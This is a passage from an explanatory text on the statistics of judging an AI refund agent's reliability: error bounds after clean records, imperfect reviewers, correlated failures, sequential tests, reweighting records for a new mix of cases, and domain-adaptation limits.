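After 500 clean refunds, the chance of another 500 clean ones is 501/1,001, or about even. Littlewood and Strigini similarly derive that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no other information should give it even odds of running as long again without failing. If the shop expects to send 5,000 more refunds through the agent, the chance that all of them go right is only about 9 percent, so the owner should plan for errors even after a perfect record.

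### Errors that nobody caught

All these figures assume that someone judged every refund correctly. If the shop relied on reviewers who catch 70 percent of errors, they would notice errors at a rate of 0.7*p*, where *p* is the agent's true error rate. Finding no errors in 500 refunds then shows that 0.7*p* is at most 0.6 percent, so *p* could be as high as 0.6/0.7, or about 0.85 percent. If reviewers catch only 20 percent of errors, *p* could be as high as 3 percent.

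The catch rate is also an estimate. Suppose the shop planted 20 wrong proposals and its reviewers caught 14, or 70 percent. With such a small sample, reviewers who catch only 46 percent of errors could plausibly have done as well. To be 95 percent confident in the final figure, the owner can split the 5 percent chance of being wrong equally between the two estimates. The bound on noticed errors then rises to 0.74 percent and the lowest plausible catch rate is 46 percent, so the bound on all errors is 0.74/0.46, or about 1.6 percent. This is almost three times the figure from the simple calculation.

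Checking ordinary work is an even weaker way to measure reviewers. In Jarmak's example, a random sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. She suggests sampling more items from groups where defects are likely and then reweighting the results.

A catch rate can also go out of date when the agent changes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a statistical test that updates must pass before an agent keeps them. Lonkar would compare the everyday evaluator with a more trusted one again for each update, because a new version may write differently and fool the evaluator more or less often. Lonkar tested the scheme only in a simulation, but the concern also applies to the shop. A reviewer who spotted the old version's errors by their clumsy wording may miss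 the same errors if the new version writes more fluently.

### Operations that fail together

Suppose the 500 refunds came from 50 product listings, ten from each, and that whether the agent pays correctly depends entirely on the wording of the listing's returns policy. The ten refunds from one listing are then the same test repeated ten times, so the shop has only 50 independent tests. The upper bound is 5.8 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

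Real cases usually fall between these extremes. A common approximation from survey statistics is to divide the number of operations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between two outcomes in the same group. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 500 refunds count as 500/2.8, or about 179, and the bound is 1.7 percent. The same correction applies to refunds that share a customer, a message template or a payment provider.

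The owner can't estimate *ρ* from a clean record, because measuring how errors cluster requires some errors. The owner has to judge it from how the work is done. One cautious option is to count each group once. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) gives another, a method for deriving a conservative bound when outcomes may be correlated.

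Dependence matters again if the shop adds a second AI system to check the first. If each gets 1 percent of refunds wrong and their errors are independent, multiplying the rates shows that both will be wrong on only 1 refund in 10,000, but that rises to as many as 1 in 100 if they get the same refunds wrong.

Butler and Finelli examine safety-critical systems in which several versions of a program, written by separate teams, vote on each answer. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, which Littlewood and Strigini take from earlier work, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

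A long test with no joint failure doesn't show that versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Assuming independence would then give a joint failure risk of about 3 in 100 million per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

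### Watching the tally

The bound also assumes that the owner decided in advance how many operations to examine. Most people watch a running count and act when it looks good enough, which can make a poor agent look reliable.

Consider an agent with a true error rate of 3 percent. It has a 4.8 percent chance of getting 100 operations in a row right, which is why 100 clean operations are enough to claim a rate below 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. Now suppose the shop displays a counter that goes back to zero after every error, and the owner drops review when it reaches 100. The agent is certain to get there eventually, and on average it takes

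(1/0.97¹⁰⁰ − 1)/0.03 ≈ 670 operations.

By that point it has made about 20 errors on average, none of which appear on the counter.

Trying several versions of an agent has a similar effect. If the shop tests five versions on 100 refunds each, and each version has a 3 percent error rate, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one makes no errors. An owner who keeps that version and quotes its record claims more than the evidence supports.

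The simplest remedy is to choose the number of operations in advance and calculate the bound once, when that number is reached. An owner who wants to check the count as it grows can instead divide the 5 percent chance of a false pass among the runs. The first run gets 2.5 percent and each later run gets half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 5 percent however many runs there are. To claim an error rate below 3 percent, the first run must then reach 122 operations without an error, the run after the first error 144, and the run after the second 167. Each further error adds about 23 to the required length. Lonkar uses the same principle to divide the allowed chance of a false pass among successive updates to an agent, with a fresh sample for each.

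A *sequential test* avoids throwing away the operations before each error. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the owner wants to show that the error rate is below 1 percent and hopes that it is about 0.2 percent. The agent starts with a score of 1. After each operation, the owner multiplies the score by how much more likely the outcome was at 0.2 percent than at 1 percent:

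- after a correct operation, by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008;
- after an error, by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

The agent passes if the score ever reaches 20. If its true error rate is 1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.008 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and at higher error rates it shrinks on average. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The owner can therefore check after every refund, indefinitely, and the chance of wrongly passing the agent stays at or below 5 percent.

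This freedom requires some extra operations. A clean record passes after 373 operations instead of 299, and each error adds about 200 to the number of correct operations needed. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2 percent passes after about 620 operations on average. An agent with a rate of 0.6 percent also meets the 1 percent target but has only about an even chance of ever passing. An owner who expects such an agent should use a comparison rate closer to 1 percent and accept a longer wait. Statisticians have also developed *confidence sequences*, which give an upper bound on the error rate that is valid at every point in the count simultaneously.

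### Very low error rates

For refunds, a few hundred or a few thousand operations may be enough. Halving the tolerable failure rate doubles the number needed, and two papers published in 1993 showed that this number soon becomes impossible to reach for safety-critical software.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it fails would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such a demand is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure at a rate of one in a billion hours.

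Driverless cars raise the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-error formula to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse than that rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own by then.

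Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving. If their true death rate were 20 percent lower, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing the difference at 95 percent confidence. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. For a 5 percent improvement, the figure is 215 billion miles. The human death rate also changes over such long periods. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and has since fallen.

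The formula behind the 11 billion applies to any comparison of a system with the people it would replace:

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*λ*₀ − *λ*))²,

where *λ*₀ is the human error rate, *λ* is the system's, and the two constants correspond to 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the shop's employees get 1 percent of refunds wrong and the agent gets 0.8 percent wrong, the owner needs about 12,400 refunds to show that the agent is better. Showing that it is good enough usually takes far fewer. So the owner should decide which of the two claims the request depends on.

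More common outcomes are easier to study. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would match the human injury rate, and that 1.6 million miles without a crash would match the crash rate. A hundred cars could cover either distance within two months.

It also helps if a test runs faster than real use. Butler and Finelli allow that a system which receives one input a month, and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, could demonstrate their one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. An agent that handles refunds could work through years of old cases in a day. But someone still has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing the answer. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), agree that cheap computing has made very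 long tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to the test oracle, the procedure that judges the outputs. If the shop replays 30,000 refunds and finds no errors, but its oracle approves half of the wrong ones, the bound on the error rate is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini also correct a common reading of their 1993 paper, which others had cited as setting a fixed failure probability, such as 1 in 10,000, below which nobody can demonstrate reliability. They say they set no such limit, because the reliability someone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

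### Using evidence about the design

An owner usually knows more about a system than its record of successes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) argues that earlier studies ignored such knowledge when they calculated the mileage needed. If a vehicle's design gives strong reason to expect it to be safe before it reaches the road, fewer miles may be enough.

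The method is a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which is more detailed than anyone's actual beliefs. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement, and the calculation uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

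For a clean record in the simplest case, it is easy to find that prior. Suppose the owner starts with confidence *θ* that the error rate is at most *ε*, and wants to claim that it is at most *p*, a less demanding figure. The worst case puts the whole of *θ* exactly at *ε* and everything else just above *p*. After *n* clean operations, the owner's confidence in the claim is then at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

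If *ε* is 1 in 10,000 and *p* is 1 in 1,000, an owner who starts with 90 percent confidence reaches 95 percent after 830 clean operations. The owner would need 2,995 if the record were the only evidence, and 3,270 with a starting confidence of 50 percent. A weak prior belief, treated conservatively, therefore doesn't save any testing.

The saving also shrinks quickly when something goes wrong. If 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 were the only possible error rates, a single error among the 830 operations would cut the owner's confidence from 95 percent to about 66 percent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworks the RAND comparison for a fleet that has 43 fatal accidents, about the number expected in 5 billion miles if the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers. With the prior beliefs used in that paper, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as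 many miles as the other methods.

The prior also needs support. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who has run a program for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million. They show that this person must have believed almost the same thing before the test began, so the 1,000 hours contributed very little. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the tests must use the same version of the software as the claim, so earlier tests may no longer count after an update.

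For the refund agent, the best support would probably come from the ordinary software around the language model. The payment function could recalculate every amount from the order and reject any mismatch. A programmer can read and test such a function, so the owner would have good reason to expect few wrong amounts.

A good history with earlier agents is weaker support. If the owner starts with no view about how often the shop's way of building agents succeeds, and all *n* earlier agents met the target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting it. The formula assumes the agents are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Five successes give 86 percent, and eight would give the 90 percent in the example. But the shop would first have to show that each of the eight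 had an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean refunds per agent.

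## Comparing past conditions with new ones

The bounds so far apply only if the agent's next refunds come from the same mix as its last 500. They don't apply to the business that is half cross-border, because only 4 percent of the record is cross-border. The owner may reply that the record is representative enough, which could mean several things that support different conclusions.

### What "representative" can mean

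The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller (1979), in *Representative sampling*, opened a series of four papers on what people mean by the term. They found six uses, which for the shop's record would be:

- praise without evidence, as when the owner calls the 500 refunds representative because they went well;
- absence of selection, meaning that nothing about a refund affected whether it entered the record;
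- a miniature, in which each kind of refund has the same share of the record as of the target distribution;
- a typical case, one ordinary refund that stands for the rest;
- coverage, meaning that every relevant kind of refund occurs at least once, in whatever proportion;
- a placeholder, which the writer then replaces with a description of how they chose the sample.

In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) looked for these uses in 108 papers that introduced datasets at a machine learning conference in 2021. Ten papers claimed without support that their data was representative, including one that described its data as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". The coverage sense appeared in 61 percent of the papers and the miniature sense in 14 percent.

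An owner who wants an error rate needs a sample with the same mix of refunds as the new business, or a record that can be reweighted to match that mix. If the shop had 500 refunds in those proportions, the share of wrong ones would estimate the future error rate directly. Such a sample is poor at finding rare faults, though. Suppose 1 in 500 of the new business's refunds is in yen and the agent gets all of those wrong. A random sample of 500 has a 37 percent chance of containing no yen refunds. A test set with one refund in each of 20 currencies, including yen, would expose the fault, but its error rate of 1 in 20 would be useless as a forecast because the fault affects only 0.2 percent of real refunds.

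Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured a similar trade-off on census records for 195,665 people in California. They trained models on samples of about 31,000 people to predict income. A model trained on a miniature of the population did almost as well overall as one trained on five times as many people, with a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912. A model trained on a sample that over-represented unusual people did worse overall, at 0.832, but its predictions depended less on whether someone was white or Native American. They used the samples to train models, not to test them, so the experiment supports the point about testing only by analogy.

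No past record can match new conditions in every respect. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find the hope for such a match in the work of Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Kiaer imagined a small barrel and a large one. He reasoned that if samples taken from every direction show the same mixture in both, whatever someone later discovers about the small barrel should hold for the large one. Chasalow and Levy object that nobody can check every variable, and that the combinations of variables would also have to match.

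Random selection would avoid this problem. If the shop picked refund requests at random from the new business, chance would decide their currency, wording and every other feature, including those nobody had thought of. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who held that only a random sample lets people draw conclusions about variables they can't check from those they have checked. The shop's 500 refunds are not a random sample of the new business, so the owner has to compare the old and new conditions one by one.

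### Counting past operations by condition

The comparison has four steps:

1. List the conditions that could affect how often the agent errs.
2. Count the past operations in each.
3. Estimate how common each will be under the grant.
4. Find the conditions with few past operations or none.

Software engineers do much of this work when they build an operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, uses the profile to give the most-used operations the most tests. The manual *Guidelines for statistical testing* reports his experience with a telephone system in which 20 percent of the operations accounted for 90 percent of the use. An AI system's owner can use the same kind of profile to judge whether the system's record fits a proposed grant of authority.

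For the first step, the manual recommends listing more than the explicit inputs. The order and timing of inputs, the program's internal state and the load on the computer can all matter. For the refund agent, the list might include the currency, the amount, the payment method, the language of the customer's message, the length of the conversation and whatever the agent has stored from earlier cases.

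The list should prioritize conditions where someone can name a mechanism that would cause errors. The manual's example is a control program that behaves quite differently in a narrow temperature range that occurs 1 percent of the time. A tester who knows this should treat that range as a separate condition, because random tests might miss it. Currencies without a subunit are a similar case for the shop.

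Counting each variable separately isn't enough, because variables depend on one another. The manual gives the example of a hospital program whose patients are 45 percent male and 10 percent pregnant. Multiplying the two percentages would make 4.5 percent of the test cases pregnant men. At the shop, perhaps half of the new refunds are cross-border and half exceed $200, but nearly all the large ones may be cross-border. If the 20 cross-border refunds in the shop's record were all small, the record would contain no large cross-border refunds, which could make up nearly half of the new cases.

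The target mix is the hardest part to know in advance. For the refund agent, the best source is probably a random sample of the other business's past refund requests. If no such history exists, the owner has to guess, and according to the manual, guesses about how people will use a new system are often wrong. Even adding one feature can change how often people use the others. Musa estimates that the work involved takes from one person-week to one person-year, depending on project size.

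An error in the profile carries over into the estimated error rate. According to the manual, it can in theory push the estimate anywhere between 0 and 1. Some researchers claim that the errors likely in practice do little damage, but the manual says there is too little evidence to tell in advance which approximations are safe. It also says there is no known definitive way to measure a profile's accuracy, even after the real profile becomes known. It still recommends comparing the assumed mix with actual use, since a large difference would at least show that the estimate may be wrong.

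### A bound for the new mix

The earlier bound of 0.6 percent pools all 500 refunds, so it applies only to a business that is 96 percent domestic. For another mix, the owner can calculate a bound for each kind of refund, which statisticians call a *stratum*, and then average the bounds, weighting each by that kind's share of the new mix.

Both bounds have to hold at the same time, so the owner again splits the 5 percent chance of being wrong equally between them and calculates each at 97.5 percent confidence:

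| Kind of refund | Past refunds, all correct | Upper bound | Share of target | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Domestic | 480 | 0.8% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Cross-border | 20 | 16.8% | 50% | 8.4% |
| **Total** | **500** | | **100%** | **8.8%** |

The bound for the new business is nearly 15 times the pooled one, although the record contains no errors. Almost all of the new bound comes from the 20 cross-border refunds. Even a million more error-free domestic refunds would leave it at about 8.4 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, the shop needs 297 error-free cross-border refunds, 277 more than it has.

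Splitting the 5 percent equally is simple but slightly too cautious. The owner could instead find the worst pair of error rates that would still produce a record this clean 5 percent of the time. That pair is 0 percent for domestic refunds and 13.9 percent for cross-border ones, which gives a bound of 7.0 percent for the new business. This method lowers the bound a little but doesn't make up for the missing cases.

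The result also depends on the estimated mix. If cross-border refunds make up 60 percent of the new business, the bound rises from 8.8 percent to 10.4 percent. An owner who knows only that this share is between 40 and 60 percent should use 60 percent in the calculation.

A record of the same size with a different mix of refunds would have been far more useful. Suppose the shop had 250 clean refunds of each kind. The bound for each kind would be 1.5 percent, so the bound for any mix of the two would also be 1.5 percent. This record happens to have the same mix of destinations as the new business, but it would be just as useful for a business with a different mix, because the owner knows how many refunds of each kind it contains and can average the bounds in the target's proportions. Chasalow and Levy describe a similar move by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 applied the word "representative"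 to sampling methods instead of samples. Under the theory that followed, a sample may include some groups far more often than others, provided the statistician knows each member's chance of selection and can correct for it.

An average can also be the wrong quantity to bound. *Guidelines for statistical testing* explains that a company can forecast its total losses from an average over all its sites, but licensing a dangerous plant requires an estimate for that plant's own conditions. For the shop, the relevant figure is 8.8 percent if the owner cares only about total losses, but 16.8 percent if foreign customers are entitled to the same accuracy as domestic ones.

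### Reweighting the record

When a record contains errors, or when there are too many kinds of case to treat separately, analysts often reweight the individual operations. *Importance weighting* gives each past operation the weight

*w* = share of its kind in the target distribution / share of its kind in the covered distribution.

A domestic refund gets a weight of 0.5/0.96, or about 0.52, and a cross-border refund gets 0.5/0.04, or 12.5. The estimated error rate for the new business is then

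(1/*n*) × Σ *wᵢeᵢ*,

where *eᵢ* is 1 if operation *i* went wrong and 0 if it went right. A single domestic error among the 500 refunds would put the estimate at 0.1 percent, while a single cross-border error would put it at 2.5 percent.

An estimate that depends so heavily on a few operations is unstable. The *effective sample size* measures how much precision the weights cost:

*n*ₑ = (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*².

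For the shop, the weights add up to 500 and their squares to about 3,255, so the effective sample size is 500²/3,255, or about 77. An estimate of the new business's error rate based on the 500 refunds is therefore about as precise as one based on 77 refunds picked at random from that business. If every weight were 1, the effective sample size would be 500.

Putting 77 into the formula for a clean record would give the owner a bound of 3.8 percent, which is too low. The effective sample size is calculated as if outcomes were equally variable in both groups, but all the errors might be cross-border. Suppose an agent gets every domestic refund right and 10 percent of cross-border ones wrong. Its error rate at the new business would be 5 percent, yet it would still produce 20 clean cross-border refunds about 12 percent of the time. The 3.8 percent bound would therefore be wrong more often than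 the intended 5 percent of the time. It is best to calculate the bound stratum by stratum and use the effective sample size only as a warning that a large record may contain little relevant evidence.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, derives a comparable correction for ordinary software. He takes a small program with a shared part and two branches, all the same length. Testers run one branch 99 percent of the time and the other 1 percent, but users run them equally often. The neglected branch now runs 50 times as often as in testing, so the worst-case failure rate of a fault there also rises 50 times. Averaged over the three parts of the program, the bound becomes

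(1 + 0.505 + 50)/3 ≈ 17 times as high.

If the testers had divided their tests evenly, a later move to 99 and 1 would not have changed the bound. Bishop assumes that faults are equally likely in every line of code. That assumption has no obvious counterpart in a language model, so his formula doesn't apply directly to the refund agent. A balanced record is still an advantage for the agent, as the example with 250 refunds of each kind shows.

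Reweighting relies on two assumptions. The first is that every condition in the target distribution occurred in the past. The conditions that did occur are the record's *support*. A condition outside the support has a past frequency of zero, so computing its weight would require dividing by zero. A program that reweights past operations may not warn of this, because it computes weights only for operations in the record. As a check, the weights should average 1. If they average 0.9, 10 percent of the target distribution lies outside the support, and the estimate ignores it.

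The other assumption is that the error rate within each condition stays the same. A change in the mix that leaves those rates unchanged is called *covariate shift*, and it is the only kind of change that reweighting corrects. The other business's cross-border refunds must be as easy for the agent as the shop's were. They may be harder if that business sells made-to-measure clothes with complicated return rules, or if the owner updates the language model before the move.

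### What coverage measures add

The number of conditions to compare grows quickly with the number of variables. If the owner distinguishes two destinations, five currencies, three sizes of refund and four payment methods, there are 120 possible combinations, and 500 refunds are too few to include a useful number of each. *Combinatorial coverage* reduces the task by looking at only a few variables at a time. The same four variables have only 71 pairs of values, such as a large refund paid in euros.

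Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, define the measure as the share of all such combinations that appear in a dataset. They also use a version that measures the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. The shop's owner could use this version to list the pairs that occur in the new business but never occurred in the old one.

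The comparison has detected real differences. Lanus and Freeman describe an aircraft image classifier that performed worse in Northern California after being trained on images from Southern California, but lost nothing when trained in the north and used in the south. The northern images covered 10 percent more of the southern pairs than the southern images covered of the northern ones. In other work they describe, retraining with a few target images chosen to fill gaps in coverage gave higher accuracy than adding the same number at random.

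However, coverage in this sense records only whether a combination occurs. One cross-border refund by bank transfer covers that pair as fully as a thousand would. This suits ordinary software, where a combination that triggers a fault often does so every time, so one test can find it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, point out that AI models learn from repeated examples, so a single occurrence in the training data may have no effect. They propose measuring frequency too. In their pilot study, uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes worsened it, and adding more data didn't always remove the effect. Frequency also matters in testing, because an agent that mishandles half of its refunds by bank transfer has an even chance of passing a single test.

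*Guidelines for statistical testing* therefore doesn't accept coverage as a way to demonstrate reliability. Testers who add cases by hand to fill gaps should leave them out when they calculate an error rate. The manual allows one cautious exception, which is to count the added cases that fail.

Researchers in aviation have tried a wider range of methods. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a consortium's report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, tests ways to assess whether data are complete, which corresponds roughly to coverage, and representative, which corresponds roughly to a miniature. It identifies more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties and applies the most promising methods to aviation tasks, including detecting damage in photographs of aircraft, avoiding drone collisions and transcribing air traffic control speech.

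The methods gave useful but indirect results. Most were designed for other purposes, and none could isolate even a subset of the influencing factors. They gave some information about tables and images, but nothing helpful when tried on numerical representations of speech. The consortium concluded that no single method is enough and that experts still have to interpret the output. It recommends using both the written description of the conditions in which the system should operate and the behaviour of the trained model, which can reveal gaps in the description. A refund agent reads free text, which is also unstructured, so its owner shouldn't expect a single score to show whether its past record applies to the new conditions.

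### A variable nobody listed

The calculations so far depend on the owner's list of conditions. The table for the new business distinguishes domestic from cross-border refunds but leaves out currency. Suppose that 14 of the 20 cross-border refunds were in euros and 6 were in pounds, and that 10 percent of the new business's refunds are in yen. Because of the payment fault, the agent pays every yen customer 100 times too much. Its error rate at the new business is therefore at least 10 percent, above the calculated bound of 8.8 percent.

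The arithmetic and the estimate that half of the new business is cross-border were both correct, but the error rate *within* cross-border refunds rose from about zero to at least 20 percent because the mix of currencies was different in the target. Bishop warns that ordinary programs can likewise fail more often, even when every piece of code runs exactly as often as before, if the values that trigger a fault become more common. The same payment code handles euros and yen, so counting how often it runs would not have revealed the change.

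Once the owner adds currency to the list, the gap becomes visible. With the 5 percent divided among the three kinds of refund that have past cases, the bounds are:

| Kind of refund | Past refunds, all correct | Share of target | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Domestic | 480 | 50% | 0.8% |
| Euros | 14 | 25% | 25% |
| Pounds | 6 | 15% | 49% |
| Yen | 0 | 10% | 100% |

The bounds average about 24 percent when weighted by the target proportions. Ten points of that come from yen cases, because the record doesn't rule out that the agent gets all of them wrong. If the owner leaves yen out of the grant of authority, the bound for the remaining business is smaller and better supported.

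Much of the rest comes from dividing 20 refunds into two smaller groups. The owner can merge euros and pounds again if there is a good reason to expect the same error rate for both. Both currencies are divided into hundredths, and a programmer could confirm that the payment code treats them identically. With those two merged and yen still separate, the bound is about 17 percent. Adding a variable to the list can therefore leave too few cases in each group to learn much from, although omitting it can make the bound false.

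To find missing variables, the owner can start by checking whether the errors and corrections in the log share a feature that isn't on the list. Someone who works at the other business may know how its customers differ. The owner can also change one detail of a past order at a time, for example by asking the agent to refund it in six currencies. Lanus and Freeman describe a more thorough method for models that developers can retrain. They leave one combination of features out of the training data, train the model from scratch and check whether it does worse on test cases that contain the combination. In their test on satellite images of aircraft, the time of day and the type of landscape affected both accuracy measures, while the maximum viewing angle affected neither.

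None of these methods can show that the list is complete. Lonkar accepts a similar limit in the scheme for testing agent updates, whose statistical guarantees apply only to evaluation distributions declared beforehand. The shop can similarly state the listed conditions with its bound, which would then read "at most 8.8 percent, if destination is the only difference that affects error".

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

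Since the list may be incomplete, the owner might add a detector that flags new cases that differ too much from past ones. It would probably flag a refund request in a language the agent has never handled, or one for ten times the usual amount. If the agent passes every flagged case to an employee, its own work stays closer to what the record covers.

A detector measures how much new cases differ from past ones, which is only loosely related to whether the agent gets them wrong. A new range of shoes may produce hundreds of flags even though the agent handles them perfectly. The detector may not flag a refund in yen, because the customer's message and order look much like those of someone paying in euros, except for the three-letter currency code. A detector that compares the wording of messages has no access to that code.

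Some changes alter the correct answers but not the inputs. Suppose the shop accepted returns for 30 days and the other business accepts them for 14. Customers write the same messages about the same kinds of order, but the correct answer is different for anyone who returns an item in the third week. If the agent keeps applying the 30-day limit, it will make errors on cases that look familiar.

Testing the detector doesn't remove the doubt. Even if it flags 95 of 100 unfamiliar requests, the test covers only the kinds someone thought to include, which is also the limit of planting errors for reviewers. Comparing whole batches of data has a related weakness, because a small batch can miss a rare condition. If 5 percent of the new customers pay in yen, a sample of 20 has a 36 percent chance of including none of them, and the comparison would then not reveal the new currency. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard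 observe that it is easier to show that a sample is unrepresentative than to prove that it is representative.

A fixed rule is more dependable than a detector when the owner can name the condition. The payment function can refuse any currency that isn't on an approved list and send the case to an employee. The rule would stop every yen refund, but somebody first has to realise that currency matters.

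## When no past operation matches the new conditions

Leaving yen out of the grant keeps the agent within its record, but sometimes the owner specifically wants the agent to work in the unfamiliar condition. Suppose the owner starts selling to Japan through the same English-language site, with every customer there paying in yen, and wants the agent to handle those refunds. The record has no yen refunds to reweight, so the upper bound on the agent's error rate stays at 100 percent. The owner may still have good reasons to expect the agent to do well, but each depends on an assumption about how the old conditions relate to the new ones, which the record alone can't supply.

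### A bound for unfamiliar conditions

Machine learning researchers call this problem *domain adaptation*, with the old conditions as the source and the new ones as the target. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a limit on how often a system can be wrong in the target.

Their theorem covers *classifiers*, programs that answer yes or no. For the shop, the question could be whether it owes a customer a refund. The theorem starts from a family of possible classifiers, such as all those that one training method could produce. With a chosen confidence, it holds for every member *h* of the family:

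target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + ½*d* + *s* + *λ*.

- The source error is how often *h* is wrong in the old conditions.
- The divergence *d* measures how easily one can tell old inputs from new ones. To estimate it, the owner mixes old requests with Japanese ones and trains a second classifier to guess where each came from. If the best such classifier misplaces a share *e* of each group, ½*d* is 1 − 2*e*. That is 0 if it can only guess and 1 if it never makes a mistake.
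- The sampling term *s* allows for having only a limited number of requests from which to estimate *d*. It equals 4√[(2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*))/*m*], where *m* is the number of requests in each group, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *v* is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility.
- *λ* is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the family achieves.

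In a favourable case with invented numbers, the classifier errs on 1 percent of old requests. Old and new requests are so alike that the second classifier assigns 45 percent of each to the wrong group. One classifier could serve both groups with a combined error of 2 percent. The VC dimension is only 10, and the confidence is 95 percent.

| Term | 10,000 requests per group | 1 million per group | No limit |
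|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source error | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| ½*d* | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| *s* | 57% | 7% | 0% |
| *λ* | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Bound on target error** | **70%** | **20%** | **13%** |

A bound of 70 percent is useless, because tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50 percent. Even with unlimited requests, the bound is 13 times the old error rate. Large language models also belong to far more flexible families than this one. For a family with a VC dimension of 1,000, the sampling term would still be 68 percent with a million requests per group.

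The bound is useless for the Japanese customers. The second classifier can sort every request correctly by reading the currency code, so ½*d* is 1 and the bound exceeds 100 percent. The owner could make the two groups look more alike by choosing a family of classifiers that ignores currency, but if the right answer depends on currency, *λ* will rise instead.

A high bound means only that this argument can't rule out the agent doing badly. The owner usually can't calculate the bound anyway, because estimating *λ* usually requires at least some target cases with known answers, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out.

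### What unjudged requests leave open

The shop may soon have thousands of refund requests from Japan that nobody has judged. They show what customers ask for, but not whether the agent would get the refunds right. The agent described earlier multiplies every amount by 100 before it sends a payment. Every refund will be 100 times too large if the shop's Japanese payment provider expects whole yen, but correct if the provider expects all currencies multiplied by 100. The customers' requests are identical in both cases, so the owner cannot determine from them and the 500 past refunds whether the error rate will be 100 percent or zero.

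Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose someone knows everything about the old cases, including the right answers, and everything about the new inputs except the right answers. They can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new conditions only if a further assumption determines how likely each answer is for each new input.

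Two common assumptions can give different results from the same data. Suppose an agent approves every damage claim that comes with a photo and rejects the rest. Half of 1,000 past claims were valid. Customers sent photos with 90 percent of the valid claims and 30 percent of the invalid ones, so 60 percent of claims had a photo, and the agent was wrong 20 percent of the time. New customers send photos with 80 percent of their claims.

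If a photo is as good a sign of a valid claim as before, which researchers call *covariate shift*, the agent will err on 25 percent of claims with photos and 12.5 percent of those without, or 22.5 percent overall. But the new customers may send more photos because more of their claims are valid. If honest and dishonest customers each send photos as often as before, which is called *label shift*, 83 percent of the new claims are valid and the agent's error rate is 13.3 percent. The owner can't tell from the number of photos which estimate is right.

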